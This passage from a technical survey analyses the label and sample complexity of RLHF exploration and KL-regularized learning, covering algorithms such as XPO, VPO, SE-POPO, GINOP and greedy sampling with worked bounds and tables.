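At β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, the first two terms are both about 22,000, so C sets the bound whenever it is below that. The proof uses a problem with one good response hidden among many. Every policy in the class gives that response a tiny probability unless θ points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can either search over directions, whose number grows exponentially with d, or draw about C responses from π_ref until the good one appears. The bound holds even if the learner can sample from any policy in the class, so an exploration bonus cannot improve on it. The base model must therefore produce near-optimal responses often enough that drawing about C samples is practical.

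Such coverage is also enough for their algorithm, SpannerSampling. In its first phase, it draws many pairs from π_ref for each prompt, but requests an evaluation only if a pair's feature difference lies in a direction that the already evaluated pairs cover poorly. Each evaluation improves the coverage of some direction by at least a fixed amount, so the number of requests has a limit that depends on d and the chosen threshold, however many pairs the algorithm generates. In the second phase, it repeatedly fits a reward and generates new responses from π_ref, keeping each with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the estimated reward relative to a second response from π_ref. It sets r̂ to zero wherever the first phase left the estimate uncertain, because otherwise a few overestimated responses could force it to make far more than C attempts before keeping a response.

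Up to logarithms, SpannerSampling needs N = R²d²/(β · min(ε, β)) evaluations and C · R²N²/β² generated responses. With R = 1, d = 10 and β = ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this is 10,000 evaluations for any C, but 10¹³ generated responses if C = 1,000. The finished policy also takes a lot of computation to run, because each response it gives a user requires on the order of C draws from π_ref. The result shows that the dependence on C can be polynomial, but it does not show that the procedure is practical.

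XPO's bonus creates a separate computational problem. In the DPO loss, the normalizing constant Z cancels, and for these policies the loss is convex in θ. The bonus contains log π_θ(ã|x) on its own, so the term −log Z remains. This term depends on every possible response and is concave in θ, so the sum of the loss and the bonus can have many local minima. Xie and colleagues note that the sum becomes convex when β is large compared with the reward range, and they expect the optimization to get harder as β approaches zero, which is where exploration matters most.

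Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case no choice of loss avoids this. An algorithm that requests evaluations only for responses drawn from policies of the form π_θ, as XPO does, cannot keep the number of evaluations polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε while running in time polynomial in d, e^(1/β) and 1/ε. The proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomized algorithms. The proof builds such a problem into the features, so that a policy generates informative responses only if θ encodes a nearly optimal solution. The result does not apply to SpannerSampling because its filtered responses do not follow any π_θ. The theorem is about worst-case features, so gradient descent on XPO's loss may still work well for a particular language model.

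Exploring within a response can relax the coverage requirement. C compares the probabilities of complete responses, so small differences at each token multiply. If π* makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as π_ref does, the ratio for the whole response is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm that returns to partial responses and explores from there, working backwards from the last token. The number of tokens it generates is polynomial in the largest token-level ratio, the number of features and the length of the response. This result requires π* to have the same form as π_θ at every token, with features of the text so far. A reward that is linear in the features of the complete response does not guarantee this.

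## Which two responses should be compared, and why does the reward range matter?

An exploration bonus changes which responses the policy generates, but each label compares two responses. If a promising new response is paired with one so poor that the result is certain in advance, the learner gains little information from the label.

Suppose two good answers have rewards 10 and 9, and a useless one has reward 0. If annotators compare the good answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 labels identifies it with 95% probability. If they instead compare each good answer with the useless one, the good answers win 99.995% and 99.988% of the time. The difference shows up only in the rare labels that favor the useless answer, which beats the answer with reward 9 about 2.7 times as often as the one with reward 10. Identifying the better answer with the same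 95% probability takes 11 of these rare labels, and annotators would have to provide about 130,000 labels in total to produce them.

### The curvature constant κ

At a reward difference of Δ, the slope of the logistic function, σ′(Δ) = σ(Δ) · (1 − σ(Δ)), equals the statistical information about Δ in one label. Estimating Δ with a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes about 4/σ′(Δ) labels:

| Reward difference Δ | Better response wins | 1/σ′(Δ) | Labels needed |
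|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 88,000 |

The κ in the offline bounds is the largest possible value of 1/σ′. It equals 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is the reward range, the largest possible difference in reward between two responses. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that κ already exceeds 22,000 for rewards between −5 and 5, where R = 10. Large ranges are common in practice. For example, when a question has one correct answer, annotators almost always prefer the correct response.

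Proofs divide by the slope, as in Kim and colleagues' analysis, to turn errors in win probability into errors in reward. An error of 0.001 in the win probability corresponds to a reward error of only 0.004 between equal responses, but the same error makes a lead of Δ = 10 indistinguishable from a lead of 7. A proof that assumes the smallest slope in every round therefore gives a bound with a factor of κ or a similar exponential. Whether the learner needs that many labels depends on which pairs it compares.

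### Two ways to pick uninformative pairs

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that the exponential dependence on the reward range is partly real for existing exploration methods. Its first example concerns VPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and adds a bonus for the best achievable reward relative to a fixed calibration policy. One prompt has three possible responses. Response *a* has reward 1, and *b* and *c* have reward 0. The reference policy chooses each response with probability 1/3, and the calibration policy chooses *a* with probability greater than 1/2.

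There is a 4/9 chance that neither response in the first round is a. The only label then compares b with c, so it gives no information about how either compares with a. The bonus is largest if a has the lowest possible reward and the better of b and c has the highest, because the calibration policy mostly samples a. VPO therefore adopts those rewards, and its next policy samples a with probability below e^(−R/β), so the next pair will almost certainly consist of b and c again. VPO is optimistic about b and c because their rewards relative to a are uncertain, but it keeps comparing them with each other, which cannot reduce that uncertainty.

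Li and Yan prove that, if R/β is at least 3, VPO has a suboptimality of at least 1/2 in every round from the second to round ½ · e^(R/β), with probability at least 0.16. This holds for any positive bonus strength. With R = 1, this range extends to about round 11,000 at β = 0.1, and to round 2.6 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02, which is close to the best β reported for InstructGPT. Yet comparing a directly with b would show which is better in about a dozen labels. The example depends on the calibration policy, and the proof does not cover a policy that gives all three responses equally often.

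An obvious repair is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so that the labels measure the differences the bonus is about. Li and Yan describe XPO and SELM as versions of this scheme with the reference policy in that role. Their second example shows how it fails. Response a now has reward 0, b has R and c has R − 2. The reference policy gives b and c with probability 1/M each and otherwise gives a. (Li and Yan write κ for M, which is unrelated to the curvature constant.)

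With constant probability, the second response is a in every round for about M rounds. Both b and c beat a almost every time, and if a never wins, the best-fitting rewards for b and c both equal the maximum. The learner then gives b and c equally often, because it has no evidence about which is better.

If β ≤ 1 and M is between 4 and e^(R/β), then with probability at least 1/64 the suboptimality stays at or above 0.01 from the second round until round min(M, ½ · e^R). The guaranteed suboptimality is only 0.01 because the bound has to hold for all these values of β. For small β, the suboptimality is close to 1, the average reward lost by giving c half the time. With R = 10 and M = 10,000, the failure can last 10,000 rounds, even though a majority vote over three direct comparisons of b and c would be right 96% of the time.

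The probability of 1/64 is low, so the example does not describe a typical run. But it rules out any guarantee for this scheme that holds with probability close to 1 and needs only a number of labels polynomial in R and log M. XPO's upper bound contains e^(4R), while the lower bound contains only e^R, so the true exponent could be smaller than 4R.

### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan's remedy is to replace the fixed calibration policy with the latest policy π_t. The learner fits a reward to the labels, with a bonus for the best achievable improvement over π_t, and computes π_(t+1) from that reward. In the next round, it compares a response from π_(t+1) with one from π_t. The label then measures the reward difference that led the learner to choose π_(t+1).

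This corrects both examples. In the first example, if π_t gives only b and c, the bonus is now largest when a is much better than both, so π_(t+1) gives a and the next label compares a with b or c. In the second example, once successive policies both give b and c, about half of the pairs compare b with c.

The guarantee covers a single prompt with A possible responses. It assumes that whenever one response is clearly better than another, by a difference of at least log τ, the reference policy gives the worse one at most M times as often. With high probability, the regret is then at most

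(τ + M^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · polynomial(A, R, log T).

The exponent of T approaches 0.5 as β approaches zero, and is 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1. The number of labels needed to reach a target suboptimality ε scales as 1/ε^(2+β) instead of the usual 1/ε². Li and Yan conjecture that any method that removes the exponential dependence must have a slower rate of this kind, but they leave open whether their own rate is the best possible.

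The factor M^β is much milder than the linear dependence on M in the second example. For M = 10,000 and β = 0.1, it is about 2.5. Li and Yan describe the bound as polynomial in all parameters, but this treats M as a parameter separate from R. If M is as large as e^(R/β), then M^β equals e^R and the bound is again exponential in R. The polynomial dependence on A is also a serious limitation. Even without KL regularization, the bound includes a term of order A²R√T, which is too large to be useful when A is the number of texts a language model can produce. Extending the result to many prompts is an open problem.

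### Improving the opponent in stages

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, also update the opponent, but they keep it fixed for many rounds at a time. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, repeatedly runs a subroutine called POPO. In each round of POPO, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the fixed opponent policy. The training objective is the DPO log-likelihood plus a bonus proportional to the average of

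σ( β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π(a′|x)/π_ref(a′|x)) ),

where a comes from π and a′ from the opponent. This is the probability, according to the policy's implicit reward, that π beats the opponent. VPO's bonus can keep growing with the imagined reward, but a win probability cannot exceed 1, so there is little to gain from imagining that a response already expected to win 99% of the time is even better.

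Like DEPO, POPO aims for low preference regret, but it measures regret against the opponent. The learner observes wins directly, so bounding this regret does not require dividing by a slope. The average regret over T rounds is of order √(d · log(N/δ)/T), plus a term proportional to β. Here N is the number of reward functions in the class and d is the number of features that determine win probabilities.

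A small shortfall in win probability can still mean a large shortfall in reward if the opponent is poor. If the opponent's reward is 5 below that of the best response, the best response beats it 99.3% of the time. If POPO finds a response whose win probability is 0.05 lower, that response wins 94.3% of the time, and its reward is 2.2 below the best but 2.8 above the opponent's. SE-POPO then makes this response the next opponent and runs POPO again. With the same error of 0.05 in each run, the shortfall in reward goes from 5 to 2.2, then 0.46, then 0.21. Reaching 0.21 against the original opponent would require an error of about 0.0015. If the error shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, that takes roughly 1,000 times as many labels as one run with an error of 0.05.

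The formal argument uses a lemma that converts win probabilities into rewards. If a response is at most 1 better than the opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability. The proof then shows that about R runs of POPO are enough to produce an opponent that is within 1 of the best response with high probability. In the last run, the lemma applies to nearly all comparisons. SE-POPO then finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best using on the order of

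d · R⁷ · log(N/δ) / ε²

labels, up to logarithms. The power of R comes from the accumulated error. Each of the R runs adds up to about R times POPO's error to the chance that the opponent is still poor, and a poor opponent can cost up to R in reward. The total error is therefore R³ times POPO's error, which requires R⁶ times as many labels per run, and there are R runs. For R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, compared with 490 million for the e^(4R) in XPO's bound. For R = 10, the figures are 10 million and 2.4 × 10¹⁷.

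The theorem requires the reward class to contain the true reward, and β to shrink faster than 1/√T. It also requires a moderate KL divergence between the reward-maximizing policy and π_ref, which is much weaker than requiring a moderate density ratio. Because β vanishes, SE-POPO can achieve the 1/ε² rate without contradicting Li and Yan's conjecture, whose slower rate approaches 1/ε² as β goes to zero.

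A more restrictive assumption is that win probabilities are linear in d known features. If rewards are linear in those features instead, win probabilities generally are not. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem by replacing d with a general measure of complexity, but that measure could grow with the reward range. Using preference regret does not by itself remove the problem, since Zhang and colleagues' bound for DEPO still contains an exponential factor.

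A small experiment in the SE-POPO paper shows how the choice of opponent affects ordinary iterative DPO, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model as judge. After two iterations, the win rate against the initial model was almost the same whether both responses came from the latest policy (86.95%) or one came from the initial model (86.83%), but the average reward was higher in the first case (−3.35 versus −4.09). This is what one would expect if comparisons with a weak opponent soon stop distinguishing good responses from better ones. After the third iteration, the win rates were 91.2% and 89.4%.

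### Choosing both responses jointly

In the dueling bandit setting, the learner can submit any two responses without having to sample them from a policy. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use this freedom in an algorithm called GINOP, which works for general classes of reward functions. In each round, it finds the reward function f̂ with the highest likelihood and, like FREEHAND, keeps every function that fits almost as well. For a pair (a, b), let ω(a, b) be the largest disagreement among the kept functions about the reward difference between a and b. GINOP compares the pair that maximizes

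f̂(a) + f̂(b) + ω(a, b).

The first two terms favour good responses, and the third favours pairs whose reward difference is uncertain. Since ω(a, a) = 0, the objective doesn't favour comparing a response with itself until little uncertainty remains about which response is best.

This rule keeps the regret of a round, averaged over the two responses, at or below ω(a, b). Let a* be the best response. If the kept functions include the true reward, a*'s true lead over a is at most f̂(a*) − f̂(a) + ω(a*, a), and the same holds for b. Replacing a with a* in the chosen pair cannot increase the score, so f̂(a*) − f̂(a) is at most ω(a, b) − ω(a*, b). Replacing b gives a similar inequality. Adding the bounds cancels the terms that contain a*, so the two true leads sum to at most 2ω(a, b).

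The remaining step is to bound the sum of these uncertainties. When a round's regret is small, both responses are nearly optimal and so have nearly equal rewards. The slope is then close to its maximum of 1/4, and the label is informative. Labels can be uninformative only when at least one response is poor, and the proof bounds the total regret from such rounds.

The usual tool for this, the eluder dimension, counts how many times a reward function can fit all past queries and still be wrong about a new one. For logistic feedback, a lower bound by Bakhtiari and colleagues shows that a global version of this dimension must grow with κ. Ben Yahmed and colleagues therefore define a locally sensitive eluder dimension. A new pair z counts as a surprise at scale ε if some candidate q for the reward difference has a total excess log loss of at most ε² on the earlier pairs, but

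σ′(q*(z)) · (q*(z) − q(z))² > ε²,

where q* is the true difference. The dimension d_σ is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is a surprise. Because of the factor σ′, an error on a lopsided pair counts only to the extent that a label could reveal it. For linear rewards, d_σ is of order d, up to logarithms, with no factor of κ.

The resulting regret bound, up to logarithms, is

√( T · d_σ · log N ) + κ · d_σ² · log N,

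where N is now a covering number, which plays the role of the number of reward functions when the class is infinite. For linear rewards, this becomes d√T + κd³. Earlier algorithms for the same problem had bounds of order κd√T.

The leading term d√T is also the rate for a linear bandit that observes a noisy numerical reward after every choice, and it matches a known lower bound for dueling bandits. In this sense, comparisons are as informative as direct rewards. Near the optimum, each label carries as much information about a reward difference as measuring that difference with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2. If the best response almost always gets a positive rating, yes-or-no ratings of single responses provide little information about small improvements, but comparisons remain informative because the outcome between two excellent responses is still close to a coin flip.

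### Why the second response should also be good

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, obtain a similar result when the prompt changes from round to round. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, first picks the response a with the highest fitted reward r̂. It then searches over all responses b and all rewards r that are consistent with the labels to maximize

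r̂(b) + 2 · ( [r̂(a) − r̂(b)] − [r(a) − r(b)] ).

The first term favours a good opponent, and the second favours one whose advantage over *a* may be much larger than the current fit suggests. Xiong and colleagues' hybrid method similarly pairs a greedy policy with a more exploratory one.

In each round, the combined shortfall of the two responses is at most the error of r̂ on their reward difference plus twice the error of r. If both errors are at most u, the combined shortfall and the difference between the two rewards are each at most 3u, so the relevant slopes of σ are at least σ′(4u). For u = 0.1 this is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. In the remaining rounds, at least one error exceeds u. Such an error slightly lowers the likelihood of the labels, even on a lopsided pair, so the number of these rounds is limited. It can be exponential in the reward range, but for linear rewards it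 grows only logarithmically with T.

This argument holds only if both responses are good. If only the first is nearly optimal, the second may be so poor that the label is almost certain. Ji and colleagues define regret without counting the second response, but when the reward range is large, the most useful second response is often another good one.

SI-CDB's proof builds on Bakhtiari and colleagues' different modification of the eluder dimension, which restricts the size of the errors considered. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object to one use of that approach for linear models, arguing that the analysis needs accurate predictions for every possible response but counts inaccurate predictions only for responses the learner chose. SI-CDB's regret bound involves errors only on the chosen pair, so it does not need accurate predictions for every response.

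### What the reward range still costs

If rewards lie between −S and S and are linear in d features, SI-CDB's regret is of order d√(ST) + κ²d²S². GINOP's leading term also contains √S, because its confidence set widens as S grows, but its formula omits this factor by treating S as a constant. The bounds differ more importantly in their lower-order terms, which contain κ² for SI-CDB and κ for GINOP.

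"Lower-order" means only that the term grows more slowly with T. To see its size, take d = 10 and S = 5, ignore constants and logarithms, and ask how many rounds each bound needs before the average regret falls to ε:

| Regret bound | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rewards: d√T | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Earlier dueling bandits: κd√T | 4.9 × 10¹² | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| GINOP: d√T + κd³ | 2.2 × 10⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
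| SI-CDB: d√(ST) + κ²d²S² | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |

GINOP's bound is far better than the earlier ones but still requires more than 20,000 times as many rounds as direct rewards at ε = 0.1. It matches the bound for direct rewards only after about κ²d⁴, or 5 trillion, rounds. SI-CDB's bound is worse than the earlier ones at ε = 0.1 and better at ε = 0.01. These are upper bounds, so the algorithms may do much better. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than the earlier algorithms for linear rewards. The theorem doesn't explain this advantage at d = 10, because GINOP's bound becomes better than the earlier ones only after about d⁴ = 10,000 rounds.

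Both algorithms also have to search over pairs of responses and over all reward functions consistent with the labels, and neither has an efficient exact implementation for general reward classes. SE-POPO is more practical for language models, despite its factor of R⁷, because it finds its pairs by sampling from two policies. Its practical version drops the part of the bonus that requires new responses during each gradient step, and Chen and colleagues prove that this changes the guarantee very little for small β. The remaining part is the average of σ(−β log(π(a′|x)/π_ref(a′|x))) over the opponent's responses.

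## Does KL regularization remove the need for exploration bonuses and pessimism?

Most of the bounds so far require a number of labels proportional to 1/ε². If β is fixed and the shortfall includes the KL term, a number proportional to 1/ε can be enough. Some of these faster guarantees need neither an exploration bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty, but they weaken very quickly as β shrinks. Unless stated otherwise, the results below assume rewards between 0 and 1, so η = 1/β alone limits how far the best policy can move from π_ref.

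### Why a small reward error costs so little

Suppose the fitted reward r̂ differs from the true reward r by an error e(a) = r̂(a) − r(a), and the learner uses the policy π̂ that is optimal for r̂. A small error changes the policy by a proportional amount. But π* maximizes J, and J is flat at its maximum, so a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on J. A second-order Taylor expansion gives the cost for one prompt:

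J(π*) − J(π̂) = (η/2) · Var(e).

The variance is over responses from an intermediate policy π′, which is optimal for some reward between r and r̂. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) brought this argument to RLHF in the slightly looser form of η times the average of e² under π′.

In the child's question at β = 0.25, overrating the textbook paragraph b by 0.1 causes a shortfall of 0.0025, and overrating it by 0.05 causes a shortfall of 0.0006. Without the KL term, the learner would always give the response with the highest fitted reward. An error would cause no shortfall unless it changed the ranking, and then the shortfall would be the full difference in reward between the two responses. In the worst case that difference is about as large as the error, so the shortfall is proportional to the error instead of its square.

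With n labels, errors are typically of order 1/√n and their squares of order 1/n. The shortfall is therefore about 1/√n without regularization and η/n with it, so reaching a shortfall of ε takes about 1/ε² labels without regularization and η/ε with it. Regularization also reduces regret over T rounds from order √T to order log T, because the sum of 1/√t grows as √T, while the sum of 1/t grows as log T. Regularization saves labels only when ε is smaller than β. At β = 0.1 (η = 10), both formulas give 100 labels for ε = 0.1, but for ε = 0.01 the count is 10,000 without regularization and 1,000 with it.

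The 2024 analysis by Zhao, Ye and colleagues uses a two-stage sampling method that needs on the order of

max(η²D², η/ε) · log N

labels, where N counts the reward functions in the class and D measures how well π_ref covers the class. Poor coverage adds a fixed cost here instead of multiplying 1/ε. With η = 10 and D² = 100, and ignoring log N, the first term is 10,000, and the second overtakes it once ε falls below 0.001. A lower bound of order η · log N/ε, for numerical ratings, shows that the second term is unavoidable when ε is small.

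These rates apply to J, not to the average reward alone. Even π* can fall short of the highest reward by up to β · log(1/p), where p is the probability that π_ref gives the best response. Bringing the average reward within ε of the maximum requires shrinking β roughly in proportion to ε, which makes η/ε of order 1/ε² again. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversion of this kind, from a regularized regret bound to an unregularized one.

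### What bonuses and penalties do in the proof

The learner never samples from π′, so it needs another way to limit the error under π′. Bonuses and penalties do this by fixing the sign of e. As the reward moves from r to r̂, the policy shifts towards responses with larger e. For an optimistic learner e is never negative, so these responses also have larger e², and the average of e² is at least as high under π̂ as under π′. The learner collects its labels on responses from π̂, so its data limit the error under both policies. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimism in this way to prove regret of order η · d · log(NT/δ) with numerical rewards, where d is the eluder dimension.

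Pessimism has the opposite effect. If e is never positive, the average of e² is highest under π*, so it is enough for the data to cover π*.

A greedy learner uses the estimated reward r̂ without correction, and r̂ can be too high or too low. Proving a guarantee for this learner requires showing that π′ gives much the same responses as the policies that collected the data.

### How greedy sampling can explore

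KL regularization keeps the candidate policies similar when η is small. With rewards between 0 and 1, exp(ηr) lies between 1 and e^η, and so does the normalizing constant Z. Every candidate policy therefore assigns each response between e^(−η) and e^η times the probability that π_ref assigns it.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, by Wu, Shi and colleagues, builds on this property. In each round, their online algorithm samples one response from the current policy and the other from π_ref. It then fits a reward by maximum likelihood and adopts the optimal policy for that reward. Its regret is of order η · e^(2η) · d · log(NT/δ), so it grows with T at the same rate as the bonus-based algorithm's regret.

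The offline version fits a reward to a fixed dataset and also uses it without correction. It comes within ε of the best J with high probability if the number of labels is at least

6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε,

where C compares how often π_ref and the dataset produce each pair of responses. If the dataset matches π_ref, C is 1. With log(N/δ) = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 120,000 labels at η = 1 and about 80 trillion at η = 10.

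Wu and colleagues also simulated the online algorithm with six responses and η = 1. Its regret grew at about the same rate as that of optimistic methods but was slightly higher.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from the bound. Their proof is easiest to follow for numerical rewards. The argument above bounds the shortfall in round t by η · S_t, where S_t is the average of e² under that round's intermediate policy. Because r̂ is fitted to past data, its mean squared errors under the t − 1 earlier policies sum to at most 72 · log(2NT³/δ) with high probability.

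The intermediate policy gives no response more than e^(2η) times as often as any earlier policy did. S_t is therefore at most e^(2η) times the average of those t − 1 errors, which shrinks as 1/t. Summing over the rounds gives

Regret(T) ≤ constant · η · e^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ).

For a fixed N this grows as log²T. The same bound holds for Bradley–Terry labels when the learner uses Wu and colleagues' algorithm. The proof doesn't need the eluder dimension because every earlier policy's probability of giving each response was at least e^(−2η) times the new policy's, which limits how uninformative the old data can be about the new policy's responses.

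### How the guarantee depends on β

Wang and colleagues also analyse a bonus-based algorithm for comparisons. Up to logarithms, its regret is of order min(ηd, √(dT)), which contains no exponential. With d = 100, the main factors in the two bounds are:

| η | β | e^(2η) | Greedy: η · e^(2η) | Bonus: ηd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 22,000 | 110,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁹ | 1,000 |

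The greedy bound is smaller when e^(2η) · log T is less than d. For 10,000 rounds and d = 4,096, that requires β above about 1/3.

Language-model training often uses β between 0.01 and 0.1, where the greedy bound is almost useless. A single round can add at most 2 to the regret, and at β = 0.1 the bound is no tighter than that limit for the first two billion rounds. At β = 0.01, e^(2η) is about 10⁸⁷.

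This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' proof that passive exploration can fail for ½ · exp(η/8) rounds. Drawing the second response from π_ref doesn't help in their example, because π_ref almost never gives the good response either. The number of rounds greedy sampling needs can therefore be exponential in η, with an exponent between η/8 and 2η. At β = 0.1, the lower bound is less than two rounds and the upper bound is in the billions, so these theorems don't establish how well greedy sampling works there.

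Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with a bonus-based algorithm on a synthetic problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran each algorithm for 5,000 rounds with 10 random seeds and varied η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret for small and moderate η, but the bonus-based algorithm did better when η was large. With such weak regularization, the greedy policy could concentrate on a poor response and stop learning about the others. The learner received a numerical reward for one response per round, so the experiment didn't test learning from comparisons.

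### The best possible regret

A bonus avoids the exponential factor, and in the simplest setting it is close to optimal. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study one prompt with K unrelated responses and noisy numerical rewards. Their algorithm adds a bonus to each response's average observed reward and samples from the optimal policy for the result. Leaving out some logarithmic factors, they prove:

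| Regularization | Regret of the algorithm | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| η below √(T/K) | ηK · log²T | ηK · log(T/(η²K)) |
| η above √(T/K) | √(KT) | √(KT) |

Logarithmic regret therefore appears only after about η²K rounds. With K = 100 responses, that is 10,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and a million at β = 0.01. Over shorter runs, the problem is about as hard as without regularization.

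The lower bound for strong regularization uses a uniform reference policy and gives half the responses a reward of either ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ. Every good policy keeps the probability of each response near 1/K, so misjudging one response adds only about ηΔ²/K to the regret. But after t rounds the learner has only about t/K ratings of each response, too few to detect a difference of Δ = √(K/t), so it misjudges a constant fraction of them. The regret in that round is therefore about ηΔ² = ηK/t, and summing this over the rounds gives the logarithm in the bound.

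This Δ shrinks with t, but the rewards in a single problem stay fixed. The proof therefore draws the rewards from a continuous range, which at every stage contains some differences that are hard to detect.

In a simulation with four responses and a million rounds, worst-case regret grew as √T without regularization. With regularization, its growth slowed over time, and it slowed more for smaller η.

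### When does an offline learner still need pessimism?

A single misleading label can show how much protection the KL term provides. Suppose π_ref gives a good response s 99.9% of the time and a bad response g 0.1% of the time, with rewards 1 and 0. Among 500 pairs from π_ref, about one compares g with s, and the annotator prefers g in that comparison with probability 0.27. If this happens and no other label compares the two, maximum likelihood sets the reward of g to 1 and the reward of s to 0. The greedy policy then does this:

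| η | Probability of giving g | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.003 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 96% | 1.6 |

The last shortfall exceeds 1 because it includes the KL penalty for moving so far from π_ref. The mistake is almost harmless under strong regularization but not under weak regularization. Yet the data cover π* almost perfectly, since π* nearly always gives s. A pessimistic learner would assume g might still be much worse than s and would almost never give g.

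*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) proves that pessimism is close to optimal at every regularization strength. The setting has S prompts, each with A unrelated responses, and n numerical ratings of responses from π_ref. The algorithm subtracts a confidence width from each average rating before computing the policy. If C is the largest density ratio of π* to π_ref, the shortfall is of order ηSAC/n when η is below about √(n/(SAC)), and of order √(SAC/n) when η is above it. Lower bounds match both rates up to logarithmic factors.

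The corresponding rate without regularization, √(SC/n), has no factor of A, because C there describes a different target policy. Suppose π_ref is uniform and a third of the responses are equally good and better than the rest. As β approaches zero, π* still divides its probability among all the good responses, so its C is only 3, whereas a policy that always gives one of them has C = A. The data are the same in both cases, with only about n/A ratings of each response, so a bound that uses the smaller C needs a separate factor of A.

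For general reward classes, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a pessimistic learner achieves the 1/ε rate when the data cover only π*. The paper also proves that, with KL regularization, the number of samples any method needs grows linearly with the density ratio C in the worst case. Similar 1/ε rates hold for comparison data.

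C is at most e^η, so coverage is a minor issue when η is around 1. The difficult case is weak regularization with data that cover π* but not the other candidate policies. In that case, the sample complexity of pessimistic learning depends on how well the data cover π*, not the other policies, while the known guarantees for greedy learning contain a factor exponential in η. If the data cover every candidate policy well, a learner doesn't need pessimism even when regularization is weak.

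The dependence on coverage comes partly from the KL divergence. KL is an f-divergence, which averages a function f of the density ratio z = π/π_ref under π_ref. For KL, f(z) = z · log z has second derivative 1/z, so the penalty has little curvature where π gives a response far more often than π_ref does. The 2025 paper shows that if the second derivative of f is at least α everywhere, about η/(αε) samples are enough, with no coverage factor. The χ²-divergence that Huang and colleagues add in χPO satisfies this condition with α = 1.

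The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), corresponds to f(z) = −log z, whose curvature also approaches zero at large ratios. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) still achieves the 1/ε rate by using pessimism. The best earlier bound was of order 1/ε².

### Finding only the best response

The learner can need even fewer than 1/ε labels if the fitted reward only has to identify the best response. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) measures the reward lost by giving the response with the highest r̂, without requiring the learner to match the probabilities of π*. An offline learner with comparisons from π_ref then needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels to bring the expected loss below ε. For greedy online learning, the total expected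 loss stays below a constant however long the run lasts. This total counts the loss from the top-ranked response in each round, not from the responses the learner samples randomly to collect labels.

Four assumptions make this possible. The reward class must contain the true reward and must be compact, which roughly means that, for any desired accuracy, finitely many rewards can approximate the whole class. The learner must find the exact maximum likelihood fit. Under every reward in the class, the best response to almost every prompt must beat all others by at least a fixed margin.

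The margin has the largest effect. With a margin, the fitted reward either picks the best responses and loses nothing, or is wrong by at least a fixed amount. Such an error also makes its label predictions worse by a fixed amount, so the probability that it still has the highest likelihood falls exponentially with the number of labels. Without a margin, the best response's lead could be too small to detect with any fixed number of labels.

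The margin assumption excludes many ordinary reward classes. For example, linear rewards with weights in a ball include the zero reward, under which all responses tie. The constants also depend on coverage and regularization. If π_ref almost never produces some response, rewards that differ only on that response predict nearly the same labels, so the exponential decay is slow. In the online theorem for pairs, the constant grows as e^(8ηB), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring under π_ref. At η = 10 and B = ½, this is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so a bounded total loss can still be very large.

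Kang tested the idea on a simulated problem with six responses and a margin of at least 0.27. With η at 1, 2 and 3, the loss per round was close to zero before round 100. In the offline version, an exponential curve fit the falling loss better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.88 against 0.66 on a logarithmic scale). These runs did not meet all the theorem's conditions, because the fitted class included the zero reward and the numerical fits were not exact.

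### Preferences that no single reward explains

A general preference model drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and so allows cycles. It specifies a win probability P(a beats b | x) for every pair and requires only that the two responses' probabilities add up to one. Since there may be no best response, the usual target is the equilibrium of a game. Two policies each give a response, and the value of the game to the first is

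V(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

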